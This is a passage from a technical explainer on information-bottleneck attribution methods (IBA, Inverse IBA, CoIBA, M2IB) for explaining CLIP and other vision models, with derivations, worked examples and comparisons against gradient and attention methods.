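# Information-bottleneck attribution for vision-language models, compared with gradient and attention methods

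## What it means to explain a vision-language model with a heatmap

A vision-language model processes images and text together, either by comparing them or by generating text about an image. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, takes a photo and a caption and computes one number for how well they match. If the photo shows a dog and a cat on a sofa and the caption is "a photo of a dog", someone relying on that number may want to know which regions of the photo produced it. The usual answer is an attribution map, or heatmap, which scores each image region (or each piece of the caption) by how much it contributed to the output. The map is easy to read when drawn over the photo as colours, but it is also easy to over-interpret, partly because of how CLIP computes its number.

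### From pixels to one number

CLIP has two separate networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that each turn their input into a vector. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step, they compared every image with every caption in a batch of N = 32,768 pairs, then adjusted both encoders to make the vectors of the N true pairs more similar and those of the N² − N false pairs less similar. The captions don't give the locations of objects, so anything CLIP learned about where an object is in an image was a by-product of this training.

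Some versions of CLIP use a convolutional network for images, but most of the explanation work below concerns the versions that use a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design. It cuts the image into equal squares, turns each square into a vector, and adds a second vector that encodes the square's position. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. An extra token, called the class token, has no square of its own and serves as a summary. Each layer updates all the tokens by self-attention, in which every token takes in a weighted mix of the others, and then applies a small network to each token separately.

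After the last layer, CLIP reads out the summary token alone and projects it linearly to the image vector v. The text encoder does much the same with the caption: it splits the text into tokens, and the vector at the end-of-text marker in the last layer, again after a linear projection, becomes the text vector w. In the version called ViT-B/32 both vectors have 512 entries. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

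sim(image, text) = ⟨v, w⟩ / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The final patch tokens never enter this formula. A patch affects the score only through what the summary token has drawn from it, directly or through other patches. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this structure to write the image vector as a sum of contributions from layers and patches. When they replaced the direct contributions of all attention layers except the last four with averages over a dataset, classification accuracy barely changed. Earlier layers still matter, since the later ones build on them. The choice of layer therefore affects what a heatmap shows.

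The question is also ambiguous, because a heatmap could explain one caption's score or the model's preference for that caption over others. People mostly use CLIP as a classifier, by comparing the scores of several captions. The model multiplies these scores, which are cosines, by a learned factor of at most 100 before turning them into probabilities. If the dog caption scored 0.27 and "a photo of a cat" scored 0.24, the gap of 0.03 would become 3 at the maximum factor, and the odds would be e³, or about 20 to 1, in favour of the dog. A patch of the cat's fur might raise both scores equally. A map of the dog score could then correctly mark that patch, although it did nothing to favour "dog" over "cat". Most methods in this field explain the single score.

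### Forty-nine cells

An image of H × W pixels cut into squares of P × P pixels gives HW/P² patches. ViT-B/32 cuts a 224 × 224 image into 32 × 32 squares, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 patches. Any map that a method reads from the patch tokens of an internal layer therefore has 49 cells, and a detail such as a dog's ear may well fit inside one of them.

Published heatmaps look far finer because researchers enlarge them to the size of the photo, usually with smoothing. For example, *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) uses ViT-B/16, whose smaller squares give 14 × 14 = 196 cells, and enlarges the result to 224 × 224 pixels. Enlargement adds no information, so the smoothness of a contour along the dog's back comes from interpolation. Methods that score individual pixels avoid this limit, but Agarwal and colleagues describe pixel-level gradient maps as often noisy and fragmented.

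A second difficulty is that a token's score may not apply to the image square at that token's position. Self-attention is global, so from the first layer on, the token for a square on the dog can take in information from the squares on the cat. Treating a ninth-layer token's score as a score for its square is therefore an assumption. This assumption seems tolerable for CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues split the image vector by patch position and used the pieces to outline objects, and their outlines beat those of earlier CLIP-based methods that also had no training for the task. That is decent evidence that late tokens still carry the content of their own squares, though they may carry other information too.

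### What counts as a contribution

Much later work builds on the definition of attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The definition uses a model F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of a signal, such as a black image. An attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to the baseline. For CLIP, F would be the similarity score with the caption held fixed, and the xᵢ could be pixels or patch tokens.

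The definition doesn't specify what "contribution" means, and there is no unique way to specify it. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, attributes the whole rise to the first number because it limits the result. The Shapley method, which comes from the theory of cost sharing and averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, attributes half to each number. Both answers are defensible, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective. Two heatmaps of the same CLIP score can likewise differ without either being wrong.

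A heatmap also treats regions as if they contributed independently, because it gives each one its own score. If CLIP recognised a dog only from the combination of a snout and a collar, separate scores for the two regions could not show that both were required.

### A bad map, or a true map of a bad model

Suppose the heatmap for "a photo of a dog" highlights the sofa but not the dog. We can't tell from the heatmap alone whether the method failed or correctly showed that CLIP relied on the sofa, perhaps because dogs in its training photos often sat on one.

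Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that neither human ratings nor human-made labels can measure faithfulness. They reason that a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached that answer.

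A box that a person has drawn around a dog is an imperfect label for judging an image heatmap. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, point out that a map that extends outside the box may reflect a poor method or a flawed model. They also note that an edge detector can produce an attractive map without using the model.

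CLIP sometimes relies on the background instead of the object, and a faithful heatmap would then have to highlight the background, even though that looks wrong. Agarwal and colleagues show a photo of a water ouzel, a bird, that CLIP labels correctly, apparently because of the surrounding water. They found this by blocking groups of similar patches from the model's attention and measuring how far the similarity score fell, but this is itself an attribution method and open to the same doubts as others. Gandelsman and colleagues provide better evidence by intervening on the model. They tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos that exposes reliance on the background. When they removed the attention heads they had linked to the misleading cue, accuracy on the group of images where the model did worst rose from 48% to 73%.

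Agarwal and colleagues attribute only about 9% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, to the background. This gives some reason to suspect a strange map before suspecting the model. The evidence is weak because the count relies on their own maps and leaves out correct answers that CLIP reached through the background, like the water ouzel.

Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could tell a model's errors from the attribution method's errors, so they turned to formal requirements. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem that researchers approach through proxies, which can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a strictly faithful explanation as a "unicorn" and would rather measure how faithful an explanation is.

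### Three families that overlap

Gradient methods compute how much the score would change if a pixel or an internal feature changed slightly. Attention methods start from the weights that set how much each token in a transformer draws on the others. Bottleneck methods replace parts of an internal layer with noise and look for the least information that must be kept to preserve the score.

These labels overlap. Bottleneck methods find their masks (the settings for how much of each feature to keep) by following gradients, and many attention methods multiply the attention weights by gradients. Specialists also classify the same method differently. Wang and colleagues list Chefer's method, which combines attention weights with their gradients, under attention. Agarwal and colleagues list it under gradients, and they put the bottleneck method of Wang and colleagues among those that perturb the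 model and observe the effect. A result such as "bottleneck beats gradient" is therefore about the particular methods tested, and their labels explain little of it.

Unlike the other methods, bottleneck methods measure how many bits of information a region supplies. Explaining this measure requires two definitions.

### Mutual information and the bottleneck

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

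D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a) / Q(a)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of two variables to the distribution they would have if they were independent. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

Say that half of all photos contain a dog, and that a detector gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not a dog is there. The four combinations of dog or no dog with detector on or off then have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. Under independence each would have 0.25. The mutual information is

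2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

A perfect detector would supply 1 bit of information, and a coin toss would supply 0 bits. Information calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used this quantity to say what it means to keep only the relevant part of a signal. Their example was speech: a transcript takes far less information than the recording and loses nothing about the words. In general there is an input X, a target Y that defines what is relevant, and a compressed version Z of the input. The aim is a Z that is as informative as possible about Y and as uninformative as possible about everything else in X. In the form that attribution methods use:

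max I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

The first part is the fit term, which rewards keeping information that predicts the target. The second is the compression term, which applies a penalty of β for each bit of information about the input that passes through.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose photos differ only in whether they contain a dog and whether they contain a lawn. Each appears in half the photos, independently of the other, and Y indicates whether a dog is present.

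| What Z keeps | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| The dog only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| The dog, with one error in ten | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| The lawn only | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a moderate β, the best Z keeps the dog and drops the lawn. At a high β, the penalty for keeping even the dog exceeds the information it gives about Y, so the best Z is empty. At β = 0, keeping everything scores as well as keeping only the dog, so the objective needs the compression term to exclude the lawn. If dogs in these photos usually stood on lawns, the lawn would also carry some information about Y.

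Tishby and colleagues originally put β on the other term, minimising I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), so a large β in their formulation means little compression. The convention above follows *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016). *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) shows that each β is the reciprocal of the other.

Alemi and colleagues used the principle to train networks. On handwritten digits, their bottleneck cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. When β rose above roughly 0.01, errors rose sharply because fewer than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits got through, too few to tell ten digits apart. Explanation methods apply the same objective to a model that is already trained. IBA, the 2020 method for image classifiers, uses a class label as the target Y, while M2IB, the 2023 method of Wang and colleagues for image-text models, uses the caption's vector. The model's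 later layers stay in place behind the bottleneck, so the result depends on the model as well as the photo.

The objective can't be applied directly to a network like CLIP because mutual information is hard to compute for high-dimensional data. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* that I(X;Z) can even be infinite when Z is a continuous, noise-free function of X, as a layer's output is in an ordinary trained network. Adding noise to a layer limits how precisely it can encode the image, which makes I(X;Z) finite.

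## How noise in one layer measures the information in each image region

Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA) adds this kind of noise to a trained classifier without changing its weights. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for convolutional networks that classify photos. For each photo, IBA searches for a very noisy version of one internal layer from which the remaining layers can still predict the class. The heatmap shows the regions where the layer had to keep information for that prediction.

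### The procedure

1. Choose a layer whose features still correspond to positions in the image. For ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, Schulz and colleagues chose a layer where the photo has become a grid of 28 × 28 cells with 512 features in each.
2. Run other photos through the network and estimate the mean μ and variance σ² of every feature.
3. Give every feature a mask value λ between 0 and 1, and replace the feature R with Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε. Here ε is random noise from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². At λ = 1 the feature passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes.
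4. Start with λ ≈ 0.993 everywhere, so that the network behaves almost as it did before.
5. Make 10 copies of the photo, add different noise to each, and adjust the mask to reduce the total loss (defined below). Do this for 10 steps with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser.
6. Calculate how much information each feature still transmits, add this up over the 512 features in each cell, and enlarge the 28 × 28 grid to the size of the photo.

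The loss in step 5 has two parts:

L = L_CE + β L_I

The classification loss L_CE is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the chosen class. It replaces the fit term because lowering it raises a lower bound on I(Z;Y). The information loss L_I, derived in the next subsection, is the compression term.

Noise with the feature's own mean and variance removes the signal but keeps the values on a scale the later layers can handle. Setting features to zero would also remove the signal, but it could give those layers an input unlike anything in training. Schulz and colleagues also blur the mask slightly at each step, because some convolutional layers skip positions in the grid and would otherwise leave a grid pattern in the mask.

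β looks tiny because L_I is a sum over k = 28 × 28 × 512, or about 400,000, features, while L_CE is a single number. Schulz and colleagues therefore express β as a multiple of 1/k, and they prefer 10/k, or about 0.000025.

On ResNet-50 at this setting, the network's first choice was correct for 76.0% of photos without the bottleneck and 98.4% with it. Adding noise raises accuracy here because the optimisation in step 5 already has the correct label, so it can block whatever was favouring other classes. If ResNet-50 labels a photo of a dog and a cat "cat" when the correct label is "dog", IBA can mask the cat until "dog" becomes the first choice. The resulting map shows what supports "dog" once the cat is masked. It doesn't explain why the network chose "cat", although one could run IBA again with "cat" as the target.

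### The information in one feature

For a given photo and mask, the noise is the only random part of Z, so Z has a normal distribution with mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. If the mask blocked the feature completely, Z would have mean μ and standard deviation σ. IBA measures the information in the feature as the KL divergence of the first distribution from the second.

For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the divergence in nats is

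D = ln(s₂/s₁) + [s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²] / (2s₂²) − ½

Let r = (R − μ)/σ be the normalised activation, which is how many standard deviations the feature lies from its usual value. The difference between the two means is then λσr. Substituting this and the two standard deviations gives

D = ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1] − ln(1 − λ)

For r = 2 and λ = 0.5, the bracket is 0.25 + 1 − 1 = 0.25, and half of it is 0.125. The logarithm adds 0.693, for a total of 0.818 nats, or about 1.2 bits. The table gives this and other cases in bits.

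| Normalised activation | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| r = 1 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| r = 2 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 4.9 |

Transmitting an unusual activation takes more information than transmitting an ordinary one, but even a feature at exactly its average value (r = 0) takes some, because knowing precisely that the feature is average is itself information. As λ approaches 1, the amount grows without limit, which corresponds to the infinite mutual information of a layer without noise.

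The information penalty also rises faster at higher λ. For r = 2, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 adds about 1.1 bits, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 3.8. The optimisation can therefore reduce the penalty substantially by making the features it keeps less precise.

### Why the count is an upper bound

The mutual information between R and Z compares the distribution of Z for a given photo with P(Z), its distribution over all photos. P(Z) is too hard to compute because it requires an integral over everything the layer could contain. IBA uses the noise distribution Q(Z) = N(μ, σ²) instead, and treats all features as independent. Multiplying and dividing by Q(Z) inside the logarithm shows the effect of this swap:

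I(R;Z) = E[D(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] − D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

E is the average over photos. The first term is L_I, which is easy to calculate with the formula above. The second is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so leaving it out can make the result too large but never too small.

For a single normally distributed feature with λ fixed at 0.5, the exact mutual information is ½ ln(1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²) = 0.35 nats, or 0.50 bits. IBA's formula gives an average of 0.64 bits. It overestimates the information because mixing signal and noise equally gives Z only half the variance of the original feature, while Q has the full variance.

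Correlated features make the error larger. If two of the 512 features in a cell always have the same value, IBA counts the same information twice. A cell with many redundant features can therefore look more informative than it is.

The approximation also gets worse in earlier layers. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) applied IBA to several layers of VGG-16, an older 16-layer network, for a photo of a broom. As they moved the bottleneck to earlier layers, the information spread evenly over the map and the broom faded. Late layers suit the approximation better but have coarser grids.

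Schulz and colleagues present measuring in bits as an advantage because it allows comparisons between photos and between models. Such comparisons need care, though, because the bound may be looser for one network than for another. At the starting value of λ, the formula gives an average of 5.0 nats per feature, but they list 2.5. They may have used a slightly different formula in practice, since the calculation would give 2.5 if the noise in Z had variance (1 − λ)σ² instead of (1 − λ)²σ². This discrepancy matters more for absolute amounts than for the pattern within one map. By their figures, the optimisation at β = 10/k cuts the average from 2.5 to 0.098, a reduction of about 96%.

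### What zero bits guarantees

If a cell has zero bits, the later layers received only noise from it. If they still predicted the class, the prediction didn't require that cell's features. IBA may overestimate the information in a cell but never underestimates it, so a cell measured at zero has no undetected information. Schulz and colleagues consider this guarantee the main thing earlier attribution methods lacked.

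A score of zero bits means that the network doesn't need the region to recognise the class. "Restricting the Flow" notes that the network might still use the region when there is no noise. In its example of a locomotive on a railway track, suppose the map highlights the track and gives the locomotive zero bits. The network can then recognise the class from the track alone, but it may well use both when it processes the ordinary photo.

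Zeros in the map guarantee something only if the model also keeps its prediction once the noise is added. At β = 100/k, ResNet-50 classified only 43% of the photos correctly, and at 1000/k the mask removed everything and the probability p of the correct class fell to zero. Anyone who uses IBA should therefore check p as well as the map.

The guarantee applies to a cell's features in the chosen layer, and each feature also depends on pixels outside its own cell, so a pixel under a cell that scores zero may have influenced a neighbouring cell that IBA kept. A score near zero is weaker evidence than a true zero, because 512 features at 0.04 bits each would add up to more than 20 bits for the cell.

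### How IBA can drop the second dog

Suppose a photo shows two dogs and either would be enough for the class "dog". Let p be 0.99 with both dogs, 0.97 with one and 0.05 with neither, and let each dog add 0.5 to the loss through β L_I. (This is a realistic amount, since β L_I for a whole photo averages about 1 at the preferred setting.)

| What the mask keeps | L_CE | β L_I | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
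| Both dogs | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.01 |
| One dog | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Neither dog | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

Keeping one dog gives the lowest loss, so the other gets a score of zero, even if the network used both equally in the original photo. A real mask can also take intermediate values, so both dogs might end up faint instead. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that IBA may discard some evidence when a photo contains several instances of an object, and that its maps vary slightly from run to run.

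*Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2021) reports better results on Covid-19 images for IBA than for Grad-CAM, which weights internal feature maps by the gradient of the output. But IBA tended to underestimate the region that contributed to the diagnosis. This is a serious problem in medicine, where a doctor may want to see every sign of a disease.

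Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, proposed a variant called Inverse IBA. It looks for the smallest set of features whose removal ruins the prediction, so for the two dogs it would have to mark both. To do this, it reverses the mask in the classification part of the loss, so that a high λ there means more noise, and it rewards a high classification loss:

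L = β L_I − L_CE(λε + (1 − λ)R)

In one test on a chest X-ray, each of six lung regions had a severity score from 0 to 3. IBA marked two of the regions that scored 3. Inverse IBA marked every region that scored 3 and one that scored 1.

More complete maps did not always match human annotations better. Khakzar and colleagues measured the overlap with annotated regions as intersection over union (the shared area divided by the combined area). On the X-rays with severity scores, Inverse IBA beat IBA for all three severity detectors, in one case by 0.245 to 0.130. On another set, where experts had drawn boxes around signs of disease, Inverse IBA scored 0.088 and IBA scored 0.114. The choice between the two methods depends mostly on whether one wants to find regions that are enough for a prediction or all the regions that could support it.

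### Tests on two classifiers

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. One test used the boxes that people had drawn around objects in ImageNet photos, limited to the 11,849 validation photos in which the box covered less than a third of the image. For a box of n pixels, they took the n pixels with the highest scores and calculated what share fell inside the box. A perfect score is 1, and random maps scored 0.167.

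Another test, called degradation, divides the photo into square tiles and replaces them one by one with a constant value, first from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order. If the map is good, the class probability should drop sharply early on in the first run and stay high until late in the second. The score is the area between the two probability curves, rescaled so that 1 is the network's normal performance and 0 is its performance on a fully degraded photo.

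| Method | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 | Degradation, ResNet-50 (8 × 8 / 14 × 14 tiles) | Degradation, VGG-16 (8 × 8 / 14 × 14 tiles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, β = 1/k | 0.606 | 0.566 | 0.573 / 0.573 | 0.581 / 0.583 |
| IBA, β = 10/k | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.572 / 0.571 | 0.582 / 0.585 |
| GuidedGrad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 | 0.565 / 0.577 | 0.555 / 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 | 0.536 / 0.541 | 0.510 / 0.517 |
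| Integrated gradients | 0.372 | 0.396 | 0.401 / 0.424 | 0.420 / 0.453 |

On the box test with ResNet-50, IBA scored 0.620 and Grad-CAM scored 0.465. IBA beat the best competitor by 0.152 on both networks. Its lead in the degradation test was much smaller. On ResNet-50 with 14 × 14 tiles, GuidedGrad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a pixel-level method called guided backpropagation, scored slightly higher than IBA, at 0.577 against 0.573.

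The setup of the degradation comparison also favoured IBA. Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's settings on the degradation score itself, but ran the other methods with the settings their inventors suggested. In half of the test, a map also scores better for finding regions that are enough for the prediction, which is what IBA optimises. The gaps of 0.03 or less between IBA and GuidedGrad-CAM are too small to show reliably which is better, but IBA's advantage over integrated gradients is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

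The box test is further from what IBA optimises, and the gap there is larger. But it assumes the network relies on the object, so it measures faithfulness only indirectly. In a third test, Schulz and colleagues hid random 8 × 8 tiles and checked whether the total score of the hidden tiles predicted the drop in the network's output. IBA had the highest correlation on both networks once the tiles covered more than about 2,000 pixels. IBA's maps also changed, as they should, when the researchers randomised the network's weights.

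### Other places for the bottleneck

Several later versions change where the mask comes from or which layers it acts on, but they still explain an already trained model. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) instead adds bottlenecks to the attention layers of a vision transformer during training.

Schulz and colleagues also trained a small second network, the Readout Bottleneck, to predict the mask, so that a new photo needs no optimisation. It takes features from several depths of the classifier. It was less accurate than optimising a mask for each photo, scoring 0.484 against 0.620 in the box test on ResNet-50, and they recommend the original version. With the predicted mask, accuracy fell from 76% to 66% at β = 10/k, rather than jumping as described above. This fits the explanation that the original version gains accuracy because it has the correct label during optimisation.

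In InputIBA, Zhang and colleagues put the bottleneck on the image itself, which gives a score for every pixel. Applying IBA directly to the image would fail, as the broom photo showed, so they first run IBA on a late layer. They then train a generator to find an image mask that has the same effect on that layer as IBA's noise. This mask gives a better approximation of P(Z) than the plain noise distribution, and they use that approximation to optimise a final mask on the pixels.

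In Zhang and colleagues' own box test, which penalises scores that spread outside the object, InputIBA reached 0.476, against 0.356 for IBA and 0.283 for Grad-CAM. Some of this gain probably comes from InputIBA's finer resolution. When they retrained networks on images without the highlighted pixels, Grad-CAM did slightly better than both IBA and InputIBA. They suspected that Grad-CAM's smoother maps were the reason, and blurring InputIBA's maps closed the gap. InputIBA is also slow, taking 24 seconds per photo on VGG-16.

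CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, so it matters whether IBA works on language transformers. In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, a language model they had trained to classify text. The noise formula stays the same, and summing the information over a token's features gives one score per token. In most of their tests, they put the bottleneck after layer 9 of 12.

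They then removed the 11% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. On film reviews it fell by 0.229 with IBA's scores, against 0.090 with integrated gradients and 0.038 with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on altered inputs. IBA also did best on two sets of sentence pairs, but not on news articles, where the drop was 0.029 against 0.036 for integrated gradients. Memory limits put the other two methods at a disadvantage by restricting integrated gradients to 10 steps and LIME to 100 samples. IBA's results also depended heavily on the choice of layer, with layers 1, 8 and 9 working best on film reviews.

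Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed CoIBA, described in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, to avoid having to choose a single layer. They found that IBA gives different maps for the same prediction depending on the layer. For a photo of a cannon, one layer's map highlighted the barrel, another's the top of the wheels and a third's the bottom. No layer was consistently the best. Running IBA on each layer and combining the maps helped only on photos that the model classified with high confidence.

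CoIBA uses one mask value, λ, per patch token and applies it to all the token's features in a series of layers (4 to 12 in a base-sized model). A token that matters in any of these layers has to keep a high λ in all of them, so CoIBA can show evidence that one layer's map would miss. The compression term counts only the information that passes the first bottleneck. Hong and colleagues argue that this also limits the information in the later ones, and that a token with a low score is therefore unnecessary in every layer. This guarantee is probably weaker than they claim, because it requires all information to pass through the first bottleneck. They place the bottlenecks at the normalisation step before self-attention, and in a standard vision transformer a skip connection carries the tokens around that step.

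Hong and colleagues tested CoIBA on 6,000 ImageNet photos. They added pixels to a blurred copy of each photo in order of importance, and separately deleted them from the original. A good map gives a high insertion score and a low deletion score. On ViT-B/16, CoIBA scored 62.6 for insertion and 13.0 for deletion, against 59.1 and 17.2 for IBA, and it beat every competitor on all ten models in the main comparison. It takes 0.062 seconds per map, against 0.060 for IBA. Hong and colleagues chose CoIBA's layers partly by their insertion and deletion scores, so these results may somewhat overstate its performance.

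The most relevant result for vision-language models comes from a test on artificial bird images, where the researchers know which body parts belong to which class. The test checks whether a map moves to the right parts when the target class changes. IBA scored 71.7 out of 100 and CoIBA 98.2, although IBA did better than CoIBA on all four tests of whether a map includes the important parts. A method for CLIP needs to produce maps that change with the target, since a map for "a dog" should differ from a map for "a cat" in the same photo.

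On ViT-B/16, IBA's maps matched the boxes around objects more closely than CoIBA's (0.297 against 0.248), but CoIBA did better on most other models, including two pretrained with CLIP. Like IBA, CoIBA tends to turn wrong predictions into right ones. With β = 1, the model gave the correct class for 88.8% of the photos it had originally misclassified. With β = 10, it misclassified most photos, including those it had originally got right. Users of CoIBA therefore still have to choose β, even though they no longer have to choose a layer.

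## Using the caption in place of a class label

IBA can't explain CLIP directly because IBA's fit term needs a class label, and CLIP returns only a similarity score. One could turn CLIP into a classifier by writing a list of captions, but the attribution map for one caption would depend on the other captions on the list.

Wang and colleagues use the caption as the target. They argue that if a caption describes a photo, a good encoding of either should contain information about the other. Their method, M2IB, adds noise to a layer of the image encoder and searches for the least information from which the remaining layers can still produce a vector close to the caption's.

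Wang and colleagues say M2IB has the advantage of needing no ground-truth labels. But someone still has to supply a caption, which serves the same purpose as a label. Other methods can use a caption in the same way. In their comparison, Wang and colleagues had Grad-CAM explain the cosine too. The IBA software library lets users supply their own loss function, so they could use the negative cosine. M2IB adds a derivation of the cosine from the bottleneck objective, a simpler kind of noise and a second map for the caption.

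### One objective for each encoder

Let X_image be the photo, Z_image the noisy version of one layer in the image encoder, and E_text the caption's vector. X_text, Z_text and E_image are the counterparts on the other side. M2IB maximises two objectives:

F_image = I(Z_image; E_text) − β_image I(Z_image; X_image)

F_text = I(Z_text; E_image) − β_text I(Z_text; X_text)

M2IB optimises the image mask and the text mask separately. It adds no noise to the caption's vector while fitting the image mask, and none to the image's vector while fitting the text mask. For the caption "a dog on a sofa", the image map may mark both objects and the text map both nouns, but neither map shows which word goes with which region. Running the image side again with the caption "a sofa" can show which region goes with that word. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the highlighted areas change with the caption.

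The target is the text encoder's vector, not the sentence itself. So if the encoder gave "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" almost the same vector, their image maps would also be almost the same.

M2IB also simplifies the noise. If f is the original value of a feature and ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, the noisy feature is

Z = λf + σ(1 − λ)ε

As in IBA, λ = 1 leaves the feature unchanged and λ = 0 leaves only noise, but the noise no longer resembles the feature it replaces.

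| | IBA | M2IB |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A class label | The vector of the other input |
| Fit term | Log-probability of the class | Cosine similarity |
| Noise | Each feature's own mean and variance | Mean 0 and one variance σ² for all features |
| Reference distribution | Same as the noise | Mean 0, variance 1 |

M2IB therefore doesn't need to run other photos through the network first to estimate a mean and variance for every feature, but someone has to choose σ². Noise with mean 0 may also be an unusual input for the later layers if a feature is normally far from 0.

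### A bound for each part

M2IB has to approximate both parts of the objective. For the compression term, it uses the same kind of upper bound as IBA, but the reference distribution, with which it compares each noisy feature, is N(0, 1). The divergence for one feature, in nats, is

D = ½[σ²(1 − λ)² + λ²f² − 1] − ln(σ(1 − λ))

The fit term needs a bound in the other direction, because M2IB wants to raise it. The mutual information between the noisy layer Z and the target vector E is

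I(Z;E) = H(E) + E[ln p(e|z)]

H(E) is the entropy of the target vectors, and the second part is the average log-probability density of the right target given the noisy layer. Nobody knows p(e|z), so M2IB substitutes a normal distribution q(e|z) with variance 1 in every direction. Its centre is g(z), the vector that the encoder's remaining layers produce from the noisy layer. A wrong distribution can only lower the average, which gives

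I(Z;E) ≥ H(E) + E[ln q(e|z)]

Wang and colleagues then drop H(E), which doesn't depend on the mask. This doesn't affect the search for a mask, but the fit term can no longer be read as an amount of information. For vectors with 512 entries, ln q can never exceed −256 ln 2π, or about −470 nats. Mutual information is never negative, so the remaining inequality holds for every mask. The bound is useful only because a mask that raises ln q also raises the lower limit on I(Z;E).

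### How the fit term becomes a cosine

For a target vector e and a vector g from the noisy encoder, each with K entries,

ln q(e|z) = −½‖e − g‖² − (K/2) ln 2π

The last part is constant. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1 before comparing them, so

‖e − g‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖g‖² − 2⟨e, g⟩ = 2 − 2 cos(e, g)

−½‖e − g‖² = cos(e, g) − 1

Maximising ln q is therefore the same as maximising the cosine. For one photo and one caption, M2IB looks for the mask that maximises

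average of cos(e, g) over the noise − β × D over all features

The variance of 1 in q was a choice. A variance of s² would divide the cosine by s², which has the same effect as multiplying β by s². β therefore sets how much similarity can be lost in exchange for removing one nat of information, rather than the relative weight of two amounts of information.

This objective is easy to justify even without information theory, since the cosine is the number that CLIP's users see. But it rewards a high cosine, and nothing in it asks for the original one. Suppose a photo of a dog and a cat scores 0.27 with the caption "a photo of a dog". If muting the cat raises the score to 0.29, the optimisation will mute the cat. The map then shows what supports the caption most cheaply, which may differ from what produced 0.27. IBA has the same tendency when it turns a wrong prediction into a right one. (A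 caption that doesn't describe the photo at all is a harder case, because the optimisation still searches for whatever supports it.)

Other captions don't appear in the objective either, so M2IB explains a caption's score and not CLIP's preference for it.

### The procedure for one photo and one caption

1. Run the caption through the text encoder as usual and keep its vector e.
2. Insert the bottleneck after one layer of the image encoder. For web photos, Wang and colleagues chose layer 9, counting from 0, which is the tenth of the twelve layers in ViT-B/32.
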